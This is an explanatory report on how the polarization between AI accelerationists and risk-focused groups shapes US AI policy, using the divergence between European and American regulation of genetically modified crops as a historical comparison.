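# How polarization between accelerationists and risk-focused camps shapes AI policy

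## The two camps and the kinds of polarization

Two loose groups of people and organizations are pressing governments in opposite directions on how tightly to control artificial intelligence (AI). The accelerationist camp wants companies to develop and deploy AI quickly, with few new rules. The risk-focused camp wants binding controls on advanced AI because its members think it could cause severe or irreversible harm. The dispute is most intense in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and now extends to elections, state legislatures and the White House.

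The camps grew partly out of the same circle. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces organized worry about AI to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of enthusiasts for machine intelligence. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted it to arrive as fast as possible. He then spent years looking for a way to design a benevolent AI, never found a satisfactory one, and now argues that development should stop. The subject stayed among specialists until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

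Meanwhile, a counter-movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, had formed on Twitter. Its followers dismissed the warnings as fantasy and suspected that safety rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals. According to Justen, fewer people use the label now than in 2024. But Silicon Valley investors such as Marc Andreessen had already popularized a milder version, and the second Trump administration adopted its hostility to regulation.

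Above all, accelerationists want the government to replace fifty state AI policies with a single national one. Leading the Future campaigns for this as a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. At its launch, Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation, as Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

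The legal tool for this is preemption, by which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same matter. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, Sykes and Vanatko (2019) ground it in the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. They describe two forms of implied preemption, one in which federal rules occupy a whole field and one in which a state law conflicts with federal rules.

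A federal law can displace state rules with either a strict national standard or an almost empty one, so its contents matter. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 asked for something close to what accelerationists want. It called for a "minimally burdensome" framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

On the risk-focused side, Public First, a campaign network that Anthropic funds, wants binding rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) lists the usual proposals: licenses for such models, compulsory audits before release, and international safety standards. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans and undergo independent audits, and made them liable for harms, but Governor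 Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Where the two-camp picture fails

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and rejects the idea of a clash between two sides. Tran counts three camps, the third being skeptics who doubt that AI will bring either utopia or apocalypse. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and worry more about fraud, bias and corporate concentration than about superintelligence.

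Adding a third position changes who agrees with whom. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes three groups, which it calls doomers, realists and boosters. Doomers and realists agree that AI carries serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a large worry at present. Boosters and doomers agree that machines with general human-level ability may be only a few years away. On each question the remaining group disagrees, so an observer who has heard only one question debated will misjudge the alliances.

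*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) is the most detailed map of American AI politics and identifies six factions. Gage wrote it for the Higher Ground Institute and revised it after the November elections. Justen's guide covers several of the same groups.

| Faction | People or groups | What they believe and want | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Leading the Future | AI means abundance, and regulation helps China and incumbent firms. They want one federal law that preempts the states. | Gage; Justen |
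| AI Safety | Public First, Anthropic, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most want binding rules for frontier developers, and some want a halt. | Gage; Justen |
| AI Ethics | Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute | Biased systems and exploited data workers are present harms. Their ideas inspired the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. | Justen |
| AI Populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | The problem is who controls AI. Many want to halt the building of data centers, the computer warehouses on which AI runs. | Gage |
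| MAGA Populists | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene | Big technology firms threaten jobs, children and traditional values. They oppose federal preemption. | Justen |
| Pragmatists | No campaign groups of their own | They work on the text of bills and stay out of elections. | Gage |

The Tech Right is the core of the accelerationist camp, and AI Safety is the core of the risk-focused one. The other factions fit neither camp well. AI Populists often back the same restrictions as AI Safety, but they are motivated by the distribution of power, and Gage notes that most of the people they speak for are open to the technology itself. A public tracker of campaign money still labels both factions "pro-safety". In Gage's glossary, "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and to the Tech Right it can mean large companies using regulation to shut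 out competitors. A count of "pro-safety" politicians therefore overstates how much they agree on what a law should contain.

They can still agree on what to oppose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after a campaign against the ban in which the progressive senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were on the same side as Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

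Hawley's position reflects a wider quarrel among conservatives. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts them into three groups. Skeptics, many of them religious or populist, want limits on children's use of chatbots or on data center construction. Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah have voiced similar concerns. Techno-optimists such as Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, believe the United States is in a race with China and favor preemption. They are the smallest group but have the best access to power. Most elected Republicans are in the middle. They are friendly to business and usually side with the optimists, but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay for their extra electricity.

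Even specialists have trouble placing some organizations. The American Conservative quotes an adviser to Alliance for a Better Future as a skeptic, while Gage lists the same group as an ally of Leading the Future. One of these placements may be wrong, or the group's views may fit neither label.

Democrats are also divided. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to new data centers in 2026, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez had argued for a three-year halt and is still pressing for more. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports this disagreement alongside data center protests by a conservative group with Tea Party roots, which is defying the White House, and concludes that neither party had a clear platform on AI before the midterms. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) argues that US politics is better described as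 a division between populists and defenders of institutions, but that Trump's order on AI doesn't fit this division, since a president with a populist following sided with economic elites against consumer protections.

Safety advocates disagree on a more basic question, whether anyone should be building the most advanced systems yet. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the work shut down. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, favor building carefully. Supporters of this approach argue that only a company at the frontier can do some of the necessary research, that its voluntary commitments put pressure on rivals, and that it can warn governments when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky's allies answer that such a company adds to the danger it describes. Justen, who reports both views, works for a journalism center that Coefficient Giving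 funds.

The disagreement matters for legislation. A law that requires audits and safety plans may satisfy a developer that intends to continue development, but it will disappoint anyone who wants it to stop.

Despite these faults, the two-camp picture reflects part of how politics works. Legislators vote yes or no on a bill, so when one comes to a vote, the six factions have to sort themselves into two sides. Questions about polarization include whether those sides then become fixed and whether they come to match the political parties.

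### Kinds of polarization

Issue polarization occurs when positions on one policy question move apart and line up with group membership, usually party. Either change can happen without the other. *Mass Polarization* (Lelkes, 2016) examined American survey answers from 1972 to 2012 and found that the public as a whole had not drifted to the extremes, but Democrats and Republicans had become more consistent in their views and had less in common with each other. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) provides a small example from AI policy. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less willing than Democratic ones to support regulation, although the two groups differed less in what they expected AI to do. The gap over regulation may have been closing, since a majority of the Republicans also came to favor government regulation.

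Those respondents hold office, and polarization among elites can differ sharply from polarization among voters. *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (Iyengar, 2024) reports that American elected officials have moved toward the ideological extremes over recent decades, while the typical party supporter has stayed near the center on most issues, though other scholars dispute the claim about supporters. Voters' views can also shift when their party gains or loses power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks opinion through daily surveys, found that average Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support starting in December 2024, just after Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may become more supportive of a powerful technology when their own party will be in charge of it. The timing is consistent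 with that explanation, but one change of government is weak evidence for a general rule.

Affective polarization is dislike of the people on the other side, however near or far apart the two sides are on policy. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two high school students for a scholarship. About four in five Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party. Even when the other party's student had clearly better grades, the chance that a participant would choose that student never exceeded 30 percent.

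National surveys show the same feeling growing. They ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and Iyengar reports that the gap between the two ratings widened from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 45 in 2020. Almost all of the change came from colder feelings toward the other party. This hostility can grow while disagreement over policy shrinks, so members of the two parties may not be able to work together on AI even if they hold similar views on it.

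Negative polarization means taking a position because the opposing group holds the contrary one. When a party leader endorses a policy, supporters of the rival party may move against it. Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) studied this effect during the 2008 presidential election. New Zealand's flag debate is a good real-world case because researchers measured opinions before the parties took sides. They surveyed voters in 2013, before Prime Minister John Key proposed a new national flag, and again in 2016, when the Labour Party was fighting the change. *If They Say "Yes," We Say "No"* reports that party cues increased polarization over the flag.

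Something similar may be happening in AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) complains that accelerationists were fretting over SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier AI that it describes as mostly harmless and in many ways good. But this is one commentator's reading of a professional community, and nobody had measured its members' opinions before and after the bill gained its reputation.

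The political scientist Thomas Bernauer uses "regulatory polarization" to mean a widening gap between jurisdictions that promote a technology and those that restrict it. The standard example is genetically modified crops, on which Europe and the United States had similar policies in the mid-1980s and then moved apart for decades.

Two jurisdictions can diverge in this way even if neither is divided by party. If every large party in one country favors restriction and every large party in another favors promotion, their laws will diverge even though both parliaments vote almost unanimously. A bitter party fight, however, can end in deadlock and leave the law unchanged.

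### What counts as a policy outcome

A legislature or government can pass, block, weaken, delay or repeal a law. These outcomes can overlap, as California's two bills show. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a working group he convened produced recommendations that shaped SB 53, which he signed in 2025. The new bill kept a concern with catastrophic risk and strengthened transparency and whistleblower protection, but it put lighter burdens on companies and invested in public computing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53. Because SB 53 is both a law that passed and a weaker successor to one that failed, anyone tallying wins for each camp has to specify which comparison they are using.

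Laws also differ in who must prove what before the state may act. Under a licensing system, a developer has to show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it. Where the law relies on lawsuits after the fact, an injured person usually has to show that the model caused harm. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for a new technology, the party with the burden of proof tends to lose.

The precautionary principle addresses that situation by holding that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) applies the principle to cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* identifies this as the principle's first global codification. The wording does not specify how much evidence makes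 a threat credible, or who decides, so two governments that both accept it can still regulate the same product very differently.

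## How Europe and the United States came to regulate the same crops differently

In the 1970s the United States was usually more precautionary than Europe. *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) compares health and environmental rules from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and finds the American ones stricter in many fields. US regulators banned most uses of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin as cancer risks, while British officials imposed no restrictions after reading the same studies. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, and over that decade companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States. In the 1970s, when scientists were still unsure how much damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, the US government banned them from most aerosol cans. The European Community, the forerunner of the European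 Union (EU), did not agree to a 30 percent cut until 1980. One British specialist suspected that officials chose that figure because industry could reach it easily.

The pattern had exceptions. A 1985 comparison that Vogel cites found that the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had similar records in controlling suspected carcinogens. American strictness also did not always follow from better evidence. Vogel gives the example of Alar, a chemical that apple growers used to regulate growth. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, campaigned against it as a cancer risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned it despite a lack of evidence that sprayed apples posed more than a trivial danger. No other country banned it.

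In 1980, the United States would have seemed more likely than Europe to restrict genetically modified crops. But European rules began to tighten in the mid-1980s, and political support for strict regulation in the United States weakened from the early 1990s. The crops reached the market during this reversal.

### A shared start, 1974 to 1982

Modern genetic engineering began in the early 1970s, when American researchers learned to join DNA from different species. Some of their colleagues feared that gut bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several others published a letter in *Science* that called for a voluntary moratorium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes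 their species did not already have, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines in 1976 that ranged from ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments to airlocks, protective clothing and showers for the most dangerous.

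Members of Congress proposed laws on recombinant DNA in these years, but none passed. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but this gave it no power over privately funded research, which was growing as companies saw its commercial promise. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

Europeans took part in this debate from the beginning. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes Berg discussing the hazards with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. The European Commission, which drafts Community laws, proposed binding safety rules in 1978, but member governments adopted only a nonbinding recommendation in 1982. At that point, both Europe and the United States had guidance for laboratories but no special law for crops.

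### The United States regulates the product

When companies wanted to plant altered organisms in open fields, US officials had to decide whether existing laws were enough and whether to regulate by product or by process. Product-based regulation judges an organism by its final properties, so a longer-lasting tomato faces the same tests whether a breeder crossed two plants or an engineer inserted a gene. Process-based regulation applies special rules to the engineered tomato because of how it was made.

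The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) favored the product-based approach, and the first two were openly interested in the technology's economic potential. The EPA instead wanted new risk assessments specifically for engineered organisms. In the spring of 1984, the White House took charge of the dispute by forming a working group, which it chaired. The group met in private, and Congress showed little interest. An early plan had included a board that could supervise the agencies and review their work. The committee that replaced it could only advise and coordinate (Hoffmann 1989).

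The group published its conclusions in June 1986 in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. The group found existing laws adequate "for the most part," arguing that they could protect the public immediately and that no single new statute could sensibly cover products as different as vaccines, crops and pesticides. It also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry." In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1986), the White House predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force and called the United States the world leader in it.

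Under the framework, the FDA handled food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture handled plants, and the EPA handled microbes that kill pests. Companies still had to notify the EPA about microbes that combined genetic material from dissimilar organisms, and they needed an Agriculture Department permit to release engineered organisms containing DNA from a plant pest. Both requirements depended partly on how the organism was made, so the American system was never purely product-based. A stricter system was still possible in 1986, because the working group expected to revise the framework, through new legislation if necessary.

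Later decisions made it less likely. In 1989 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, endorsed the product-based principle. The FDA applied it to food in May 1994, when it judged Calgene's Flavr Savr, a slow-softening tomato, to be as safe as conventionally bred tomatoes. Later engineered foods did not need a comprehensive scientific review merely because they were engineered, and they did not need a label unless the food itself raised a safety problem. The EPA proposed stricter rules for plants engineered to resist pests, but the proposal stalled after agricultural scientists and their supporters in Congress protested.

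American farmers adopted the seeds quickly. The area planted with modified crops grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, to about a third of the country's corn and cotton and more than half of its soybeans. Yet as late as August 1999, only 33 percent of Americans knew that supermarkets sold modified foods, and fewer than 3 percent knew that soybeans were among the engineered crops. In a January 1999 *Time* poll, 81 percent favored mandatory labels. Low awareness therefore accounts for some of the apparent American acceptance.

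### Europe regulates the process

The European Commission's departments, called directorates-general, divided over biotechnology much as the American agencies had, but a different side won. The directorates for research and industry claimed the subject first, and in 1984 the Commission set up a steering committee on biotechnology that did not include the environment directorate. A year later that committee created a technical group to work on regulation. This group included the environment directorate, which became the lead department for the new law.

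*Institutions and Science in the Authorization of GMO Releases* (Kritikos, 2007) argues that these institutional arrangements were decisive for the licensing system that followed. The environment directorate wrote a process-based draft. The research directorate objected strongly but could not change the text once it had gone to the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote.

The Commission also had a commercial reason to legislate. According to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*, it announced its plans in 1986 because national rules were beginning to differ, which threatened the single market. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law that June, the same month the United States published its framework.

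Control of the draft also determined which ministers would vote on it. In March 1990 a member of the British Parliament asked what the education and science secretary had told Europe's science ministers about the coming rules. Hansard's *Genetic engineering* records the reply that the secretary had made no representations because the matter was before the environment ministers. If the research directorate had written the draft and science ministers had voted on it, Europe might have adopted something closer to the American framework.

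In April 1990 the ministers adopted the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC of 23 April 1990 on the deliberate release* (1990). Directive 90/220 defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material someone had changed in a way that mating or natural recombination would not produce. It exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Two plants with the same new trait could therefore face very different rules. A company that wanted to sell a modified crop had to go through these steps:

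1. It applied to the authorities of the country where it first planned to sell the product, with an assessment of the environmental risks. They had 90 days to reject the application or forward it to the Commission with a favorable opinion.
2. Other governments then had 60 days to object and give reasons. If none did, the first country gave its consent, and the product could go on sale throughout the Community.
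3. If governments could not settle an objection, the Commission proposed a decision to a committee of national representatives, whose votes carried different weights.
4. If the committee did not support the proposal, it went to the Council. If ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission adopted its own proposal.
5. After a favorable decision, the country that had received the application still had to issue the consent.

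Governments could not normally block an approved product. But under Article 16, the safeguard clause, a country with "justifiable reasons" to think such a product dangerous could provisionally ban it. The Community then had three months to rule on the ban through the same committee procedure.

The directive did not yet commit Europe to restriction. Tiberghien and Papic point out that European governments still supported "substantial equivalence," the principle that modified foods should not face tougher treatment than conventionally bred ones. In 1994 they backed a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that based food safety rules on scientific evaluation. The Commission also set out to loosen the directive. In 1993 it argued that strict biotechnology rules put European companies at a disadvantage against American and Japanese ones, according to von Homeyer's *The Revision of the Direction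 on the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified*.

In a 1995 consumer survey, Europeans were already more worried than Americans. A later survey used a slightly different question, so the two columns below do not measure a trend.

| Country | Called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, 1995 | Called genetic modification a serious risk in food, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
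| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 48% | no figure |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| France | 38% | no figure |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

In the 1995 survey, Britain and France had the lowest European figures, and their governments were among the technology's strongest supporters. Both governments later changed course, which would have been hard to predict from the survey.

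Approvals were slow even before the public took much interest. In 1995 the Commission complained that every product so far had drawn an objection from at least one country. A modified oilseed rape from a British applicant won enough votes for approval in February 1995, but disputes over labeling held it up until mid-1997, when the company agreed to label it voluntarily.

### The shipments of 1996

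In 1996 American farmers harvested their first genetically modified soybeans. They made up only about 2 percent of the US soybean crop, but exporters shipped them together with ordinary beans. The EU imported 25 to 40 percent of American soybeans, and food manufacturers used soy in more than half of all processed foods. The shipments were legal because the EU had approved the modified beans. American maize followed in November, a month before the EU approved a modified variety, although US officials denied that the first cargoes contained modified maize.

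European food retailers and the trade association EuroCommerce demanded that American suppliers keep modified and conventional soybeans apart. Unilever's German division canceled an order for 650,000 metric tons unless the seller could guarantee that it contained no modified beans. Monsanto, the American company that developed the beans, chose not to label them.

That choice gave opponents an argument that did not require proof of harm. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, describes how Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against modified food when the shipments arrived, a few months after the mad cow disease crisis. It argued that American corporations were forcing potentially dangerous products on people who could not avoid them. Labels or a separate supply might have weakened that complaint, at some cost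 to exporters.

Supermarkets began to withdraw products they could legally sell. The Austrian chains Spar and Julius Meinl declared their ranges free of modified ingredients in late 1996, and Iceland, a British frozen food retailer, did the same for its own brand in early 1998. In February 1999 all the major British chains announced bans on modified ingredients in their own-brand products. The next month Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined retailers including Carrefour of France and Migros of Switzerland to find supplies of unmodified ingredients.

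EU labeling law changed several times over the same period. The Novel Food Regulation, in force from May 1997, required labels on new foods whose characteristics differed from those of existing foods. It did not cover the soybeans and maize that had caused the dispute, because the EU had approved them earlier. A measure in September 1997 extended the requirement to them. In 1998 ministers agreed to require labels where tests could detect modified DNA or protein, and in January 2000 the EU set the threshold at 1 percent. By then retailers had stopped selling nearly all labeled food.

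In 1998, Monsanto tried to win over the public with a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France. The share of surveyed British consumers with a negative opinion of genetically modified organisms rose from 44 percent before the campaign to 51 percent afterward. In France, the share who said they would not buy modified food rose by less.

The advertisements may have drawn attention to a subject that many people had ignored, but the surveys cannot separate their effect from that of other events. In June that year, Prince Charles said that genetic engineering took mankind into realms that belonged to God. That summer, the food researcher Arpad Pusztai said on television that he had evidence of danger to health, and he lost his job soon afterward. When a group of scientists publicly supported him in February 1999, genetically modified food led the news in the British press and on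 television for more than a week.

### How approvals stopped

While retailers were dealing with soybeans, governments were arguing over an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. In April 1996 seven countries opposed its approval or abstained in the committee. When the Commission's proposal reached the Council, only France, which had submitted the application, voted for it. Ministers could reject the proposal only unanimously, so France's vote was enough to prevent rejection. The Commission hesitated and consulted three scientific committees. All three gave favorable opinions, and it approved the maize in December.

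The approval was lawful, but it had almost no political support. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy used the safeguard clause to ban the maize, though Italy soon lifted its ban. The Commission's scientists dismissed the arguments for the other two bans, but in November 1997 the Commission could not get enough votes in the committee to lift them. The issue then went to the environment ministers, who failed to decide. By late 1998 the Commission was free to act alone against Austria and Luxembourg, but von Homeyer reports that it held back because it feared a political backlash. Enforcement then might have stopped other governments from imposing their own bans, or it might have angered them further.

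France did more damage to the system than the countries that had opposed the maize from the start. In early 1997 its government allowed imports of the maize it had sponsored but refused to let farmers grow it. A new left-wing government permitted cultivation in November, with special monitoring, but also suspended modified crops with wild relatives, such as oilseed rape. France had already sponsored applications for some of those crops. Since the sponsoring country had to issue the final consent, France's refusal to issue it kept them out of the entire EU. France did not invoke the safeguard clause, and Directive 90/220 offered no other legal basis for its actions.

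Britain, the other large supporter, agreed with producers in October 1998 to postpone planting herbicide-resistant crops for one year and insect-resistant crops for three. Greece banned a modified oilseed rape the same month, and Denmark announced a one-year voluntary moratorium in November.

Approvals had in practice stopped during 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had revised the directive. The Commission had warned that a halt would breach existing law, but it accepted the ministers' stricter draft in place of its own, hoping that a quick agreement would restart approvals. The Commission had begun the revision to ease the burden on companies, but the directive that resulted in 2001 was tougher, and the halt continued even after that.

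### Trade and the complaint of 2003

By mid-1999 the EU had licensed eighteen genetically modified products, nine of them crops, while the US Department of Agriculture had approved fifty crops. *Division of Powers Between the EU and the Member States* gives the same European total and says companies and researchers notified regulators of more than a thousand experimental releases under Directive 90/220. European restrictions affected sales much more than research.

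The difference in approvals disrupted trade. The United States had approved eleven modified varieties of maize and the EU only four, so American shipments that mixed varieties could be refused entry. The US share of European maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999. American soybean exports to Europe also dropped sharply, but the Department of Agriculture attributed most of the decline between 1997 and 1998 to cheaper Argentine soybeans, many of which were also genetically modified.

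In 1999 campaigners tried to start a similar revolt in the United States. In May *Nature* reported that modified maize could kill monarch butterfly larvae in laboratory tests, and the butterfly became a symbol for opponents. Members of Congress introduced a labeling bill in November, and the FDA held hearings around the country. Some large buyers, including McDonald's and Frito-Lay, said they would avoid modified ingredients. But in 2000 a National Academy of Sciences panel endorsed the safety of the modified foods already on sale, while asking for stronger oversight and more long-term research. The United States kept its product-based system.

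In May 2003 the United States, joined by Canada and Argentina, challenged the European halt at the WTO. Kenneally and O'Farrell explain in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* that the three governments made a procedural case against the EU's failure to approve new products, although Washington also wanted to sell more crops. The complaint relied on a principle Europe had accepted in 1994, that food safety decisions should follow scientific evaluation without undue delay.

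## Why the split over modified crops widened

In 1990 Europe and the United States had different procedures for approving modified crops, but regulators on both sides expected to approve them. By the end of the decade Europe had stopped approving them. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) traces the change to the contest between campaigners and companies inside each market and to the relationship between central authorities and their member countries or states. Both processes pushed European rules toward restriction and helped keep American rules permissive.

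### Campaigners against a divided food industry

Economic theories of regulation usually predict that industry will defeat consumer and environmental groups, whose large and varied memberships are hard to organize. Bernauer argues that these groups organize more easily when public outrage is high, by which he means that people view a technology negatively and have little trust in the agencies that regulate it. Outrage was higher in Europe, so European campaigners found it easier to organize.

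They used their support against food processors and retailers, which depended on the public's goodwill and had little to gain from modified ingredients. Most of the early crops made pests or weeds easier for farmers to control but did not improve the food or make it much cheaper. Bernauer cites a 1999 estimate that full adoption worldwide would lower the price of maize by at most 4.9 percent and that of soybeans by 1.7 percent. Supermarkets therefore gave up little by dropping modified ingredients and risked losing customers if they kept them.

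Processors and retailers moved toward supporting stricter rules, and opposition grew among European farmers, which left biotech firms with few allies in their own supply chain. Bernauer adds that fewer companies dominated food retailing in Europe than in the United States. This probably mattered because a few chains could close much of the market to modified crops by changing their own-brand recipes.

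American seed companies, farmers, processors and retailers mostly stayed together. Their alliance came under strain in 2000, when StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in human food. Farmers also worried about losing export sales, but larger government subsidies eased their quarrel with the seed companies. According to *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003), American campaigners had less public anger to draw on and almost no part in making policy.

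### Ratcheting up and centralized laxity

The contest between interest groups explains why some European countries turned against modified crops, but not why the whole EU ended up with rules close to those its strictest members wanted. Bernauer explains the EU-wide rules by pointing to the single market. EU members had to let farm goods move freely across their borders, but they kept considerable power over health and the environment. When one country restricted a modified crop, a product legal in a neighboring country could lose part of its market.

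Governments that favored biotechnology then had to choose between a fragmented market and stricter common rules. They could not persuade the others to loosen their rules, because strict regulation had strong public support in about half of the member countries. They accepted stricter common rules because they judged that disrupted trade would harm them more than restrictions on one technology. Strict countries could then tighten their own rules further and start the process again. This process, in which stricter members pull rules upward across a whole federal system, is called ratcheting up. It was hard to reverse because a minority of members could block attempts to relax the rules.

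In the United States, three federal agencies held most of the power over modified crops, and the law left states little room to add restrictions. Permissive rules lasted as a result, a pattern Bernauer calls centralized laxity. A federal law that preempted state AI rules and put little in their place would have the same effect.

He thought the main reasons for permissive American rules were the public's fairly positive view of the crops and the weak campaigns against them, rather than centralized laxity. He saw the federal structure as a second barrier, which would slow any change if opinion turned. That barrier might be overcome if a few large states required labels, farmers elsewhere met the standard to keep selling there, and federal agencies eventually followed. In 2003 he thought this was still a long way off.

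Freedom to act alone may not be enough to start a ratchet toward stricter standards. Beinisch, reviewing a 2012 book by Vogel, asks why Germany could raise environmental standards across the EU while California had much less influence in the United States. California was free to act, and some of its standards for vehicle and greenhouse gas emissions were stricter than Europe's. One likely reason is that Germany votes on EU law in the Council of Ministers, whereas California's government has no vote on federal rules. An EU member whose strict standards threaten the common market can therefore also help write the law that restores common rules.

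### Mad cow disease and the loss of trust

Bernauer takes European distrust of regulators as one of his starting points. Vogel argues that much of this distrust came from a series of scandals that changed European attitudes to risk, and that the most important for food was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

For years the British government insisted that BSE was no danger to people. The European Commission accepted this on the advice of a veterinary committee that had a British chairman and mostly reflected the thinking of the British agriculture ministry. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, probably from exposure to BSE. The Commission banned exports of British beef and required the slaughter of large numbers of cattle. About a hundred Europeans had died of the variant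 when Vogel wrote in 2003, far fewer than feared.

A month after the British announcement, the Commission approved Monsanto's modified soybeans, again on the advice of scientists who saw no risk. The advice on soybeans may have been much better than the advice on beef, but consumers could not easily tell. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of British people strongly opposed to modified food rose from 29 to 40 percent. The major British supermarket chains announced their bans on modified ingredients in early 1999, after opposition had risen, as Bernauer's theory predicts.

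Politicians learned from other failures, unrelated to crops, that reacting too late could hurt them badly. In France, more than a thousand hemophiliacs died after doctors gave them blood contaminated with HIV, and courts convicted three senior medical officials. In 1999, dioxin in Belgian food brought down the country's government. French ministers later accepted nearly every recommendation from their new food safety agency.

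Support for caution also spread from one country to another. In the 1980s Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark usually wanted strict environmental and health rules, while Britain, France and Italy resisted them. In 1997 the French Greens joined the government for the first time, and their leader became environment minister. The EU's institutions also gave campaigners more ways to influence policy, especially the European Parliament, whose powers grew with each treaty. Vogel compares the fifteen member governments to American courts and congressional hearings, as places where a group that had lost elsewhere could try again. A victory in one country usually put the issue on the agenda of the others.

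The same theory can also explain American strictness in earlier decades. The drug thalidomide, Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant all damaged Americans' confidence in regulators and led to tighter rules. Vogel suggests that by the 1990s American officials had become more wary of false alarms.

Mad cow disease can't explain how the difference began, however, because Europe adopted its special law for modified organisms in 1990, six years before the British announcement. Vogel argues that the 1990 rules were not substantially different from American ones, but that is hard to accept, given Europe's process-based licensing. The scandal also came too late to explain the early opposition. Most Austrians were already worried in the 1995 survey, and Austria was among the first countries to ban the approved maize. The scandal seems to have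 mattered most where opposition had been weakest, above all in Britain.

### Two descriptions of the same crop

Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, starts earlier, with a disagreement over what a modified crop is. She describes two policy paradigms, or sets of assumptions about what a problem is and whose knowledge should settle it. In one, genetic engineering is the latest and most precise method of plant breeding, and scientists can measure its risks. In the other, it produces something new whose long-term effects nobody yet knows. The United States and the EU later defended these two positions against each other at the WTO.

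The second view won in Europe in the late 1980s largely because its supporters included the Commission's environment directorate and many members of the European Parliament. The Parliament came within one vote of backing a five-year ban on the sale of some engineered products. The biotechnology industry was too poorly organized to argue its case effectively.

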